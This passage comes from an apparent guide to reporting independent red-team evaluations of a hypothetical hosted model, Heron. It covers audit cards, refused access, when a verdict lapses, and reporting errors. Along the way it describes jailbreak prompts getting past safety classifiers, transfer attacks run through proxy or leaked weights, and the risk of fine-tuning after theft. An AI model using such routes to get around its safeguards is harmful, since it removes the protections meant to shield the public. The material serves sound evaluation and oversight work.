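Heron's fine-tuning result rules out the first kind. It leaves the second open, because customers can't retrain Heron, and the classifiers and account bans still restrict their access to whatever the weights contain. Clymer and colleagues wrote a safety case for this situation, in which they assume that the assistant would give meaningful help without its safeguards and still try to show that the risk is low. Almost every current model fails a fine-tuning test, so a failure alone is a poor reason to withdraw a hosted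 service.

But if Heron had passed, the evaluator could have said that even an unforeseen prompt would probably not bring out much. Instead, the developer's case for the hosted service depends entirely on the safeguards, and six prompts have already got through them.

The safety case has its own weak point on theft. One of its main claims is that the safeguards will stay in place, based partly on a judgement that no outsider seems both motivated and able to remove them. That may be reasonable for novices, but it is the assumption most in need of checking for a model that a capable state would want to steal. A theft would also make the one-month response ineffective.

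### Reporting the access

Readers can't interpret any of these verdicts without knowing the conditions under which it was reached. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting those conditions, either as a separate document or as a section of an existing report. The form covers who the auditors are, what they evaluated and how, their access and resources, the integrity of the process (who chose and paid them, for example), and who reviewed the work. Throughout, the auditors justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

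Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports on frontier models, published between 2023 and early 2025, from 0 to 2 on each item. Only seven gave any details of access and resources, and none got full marks for them. Integrity scored lowest, with an average of 0.15. The scores measure disclosure rather than quality, so a report that had no outside review can still get full marks for that item if it says so and explains why. Governance frameworks are partly responsible for the gaps, since only two of the 21 that Staufer and colleagues examined called for reporting auditors' access and resources. Reporting may have improved since early 2025.

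For Heron, the access section of the card could look like this:

| Request | Outcome | Effect on the verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the hosted service | Granted, 100 a day for ten working days | Too few to test for failure rates well below 0.5% |
| Queries with the classifiers off | Too short to use: granted on the last afternoon, with no queries left | No separate result for Heron's own refusals |
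| Gradients | Refused | No direct search on Heron, so the transfer result is a minimum |
| Fine-tuning | Refused, but the developer ran the evaluator's specification | The verdict on theft relies on the developer's logs |
| Classifier thresholds | Granted, then redacted from the public report | Readers can't compare the tested settings with later ones |
| List of people who can copy the weights | Refused | Insiders and the likelihood of theft not assessed |

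Reports leave out the last column more often than any other. Transluce has promised to include it in its report on OpenAI by publishing how each granted or declined request affected its conclusions. It will also document its working conditions under AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum.

A limit on queries belongs in the table even when the developer considers the access generous. Charnock and colleagues note that rate limits can keep evaluators from getting statistically significant results. Testing Heron for a failure rate of 0.1% would take 2,995 queries without a failure, or 30 working days at 100 queries a day. If the evaluator had asked to run that test, it would be misleading to record the access as "Granted".

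Where a redaction hides evidence, the public version should still state which verdict the evidence supported and whether that verdict would stand without it. It should also include disagreements. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks companies to let evaluators share how their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of company staff. For example, Heron's developer might object that a multiple-choice score doesn't show that a thief could do anything dangerous. That is a fair point, and the report should print it next to the verdict.

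A real dispute shows how "not assessed" can arise partway through an evaluation. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in early December 2026 Alex Meinke, Apollo Research's head of research, said OpenAI had reduced the scope of Apollo's embedded assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that researchers at Nightingale said the limits could keep Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. If Meinke's description is right and nothing changes, Apollo will have to mark the rest of its original plan as not assessed, and the lack of findings there would not count as a favourable result.

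### When to reopen the verdict

Staufer and colleagues examined 20 reports, and none explained what would make its results obsolete. Heron's report should list the events that would do so, and the agreement should require the developer to tell the evaluator when one happens, because outsiders may not notice that a classifier has changed.

| Event | Verdicts to reopen | First step |
|---|---|---|
| Heron's weights leak | All of them | Treat theft as a fact; search for prompts on the leaked copy and try them on the service, if the law and the developer allow |
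| The developer releases a related open-weight model | Transferred attacks | Repeat the search with the new model as a proxy |
| Someone discovers a new class of attack | All users of the hosted service | Try it on a fresh sample of requests |
| The developer changes the safeguards | All users of the hosted service | Repeat the plain and transferred requests on the new configuration |
| The service adds fine-tuning or token probabilities | Customers with those features | Test the new feature before launch |

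A leak also weakens the hosted service's defenses. Attackers with the copy no longer need a proxy model, and prompts that get past the model's refusals on the copy should get past them on the service too. The service would then have only its classifiers and account controls to block those attacks.

AISI also lists new tools, such as web search, and longer context windows among the changes that call for new tests. Either could let Heron's users get around the suppression.

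Improvements to the safeguards need retesting as much as cuts do. Suppose the developer blocks all six working prompts and asks for a better verdict. Sending those six again would show only that they are now blocked. The evaluator has to search for new prompts and try them on new requests. If none of 200 attempts then worked, the success rate for that kind of attack would be at most about 1.5%, with 95% confidence. The report would keep the old 3% as the result for the earlier configuration.

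Some changes will go unnoticed, so the verdict should also have an expiry date. A year is probably too long for a hosted model whose developer updates the classifiers every few weeks.

### Common errors and their signs

Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* recommends asking what someone is claiming about an AI system, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two. Most faulty reports on attackers fail to show that their tests support their claims, and readers can often notice this without technical knowledge.

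| Error | Sign in the report |
|---|---|
| Treating one attacker as all attackers | "Safe" or "robust" with no mention of who was attacking, or with what time and money |
| Treating no failures as no risk | "0%" without the number of queries or an upper limit |
| Counting near-copies as independent tests | Thousands of prompts, but no word on how many templates they came from |
| Mixing different success rates | A percentage that could refer to attempts, requests or campaigns |
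| Trusting a weak proxy | A failed transfer attack with no named proxy and no estimate of what it misses |
| Stopping the fine-tuning too early | A single training run, with no budget and no reference model |
| Testing a different system from the one on sale | No model version, test dates or classifier settings |
| Hiding a bad result in an average | One overall safety score |
| Passing over refused access | A list of what the evaluator received, but not of what it asked for |
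| Letting old results stand | No expiry date and no events that would trigger a retest |

Unstated assumptions are harder to spot. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that regulators should require developers to identify and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, such as that they have considered every serious threat, that the test tasks represent real ones well, and that the testers elicited the model's full ability. An evaluation depends on assumptions even if its report doesn't list them. In Heron's case, the verdict on theft assumes that answers to multiple-choice questions are some evidence of practical ability, and a reader who doubts this should give that verdict less weight.

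Selective reporting may leave no sign unless the evaluator published the plan beforehand. Heron's plan committed the evaluator to 1,000 queries and a fine-tuning test. If the final report described 600 plain requests and 200 more queries, all without a failure, a reader with the plan could ask about the 200 missing queries.
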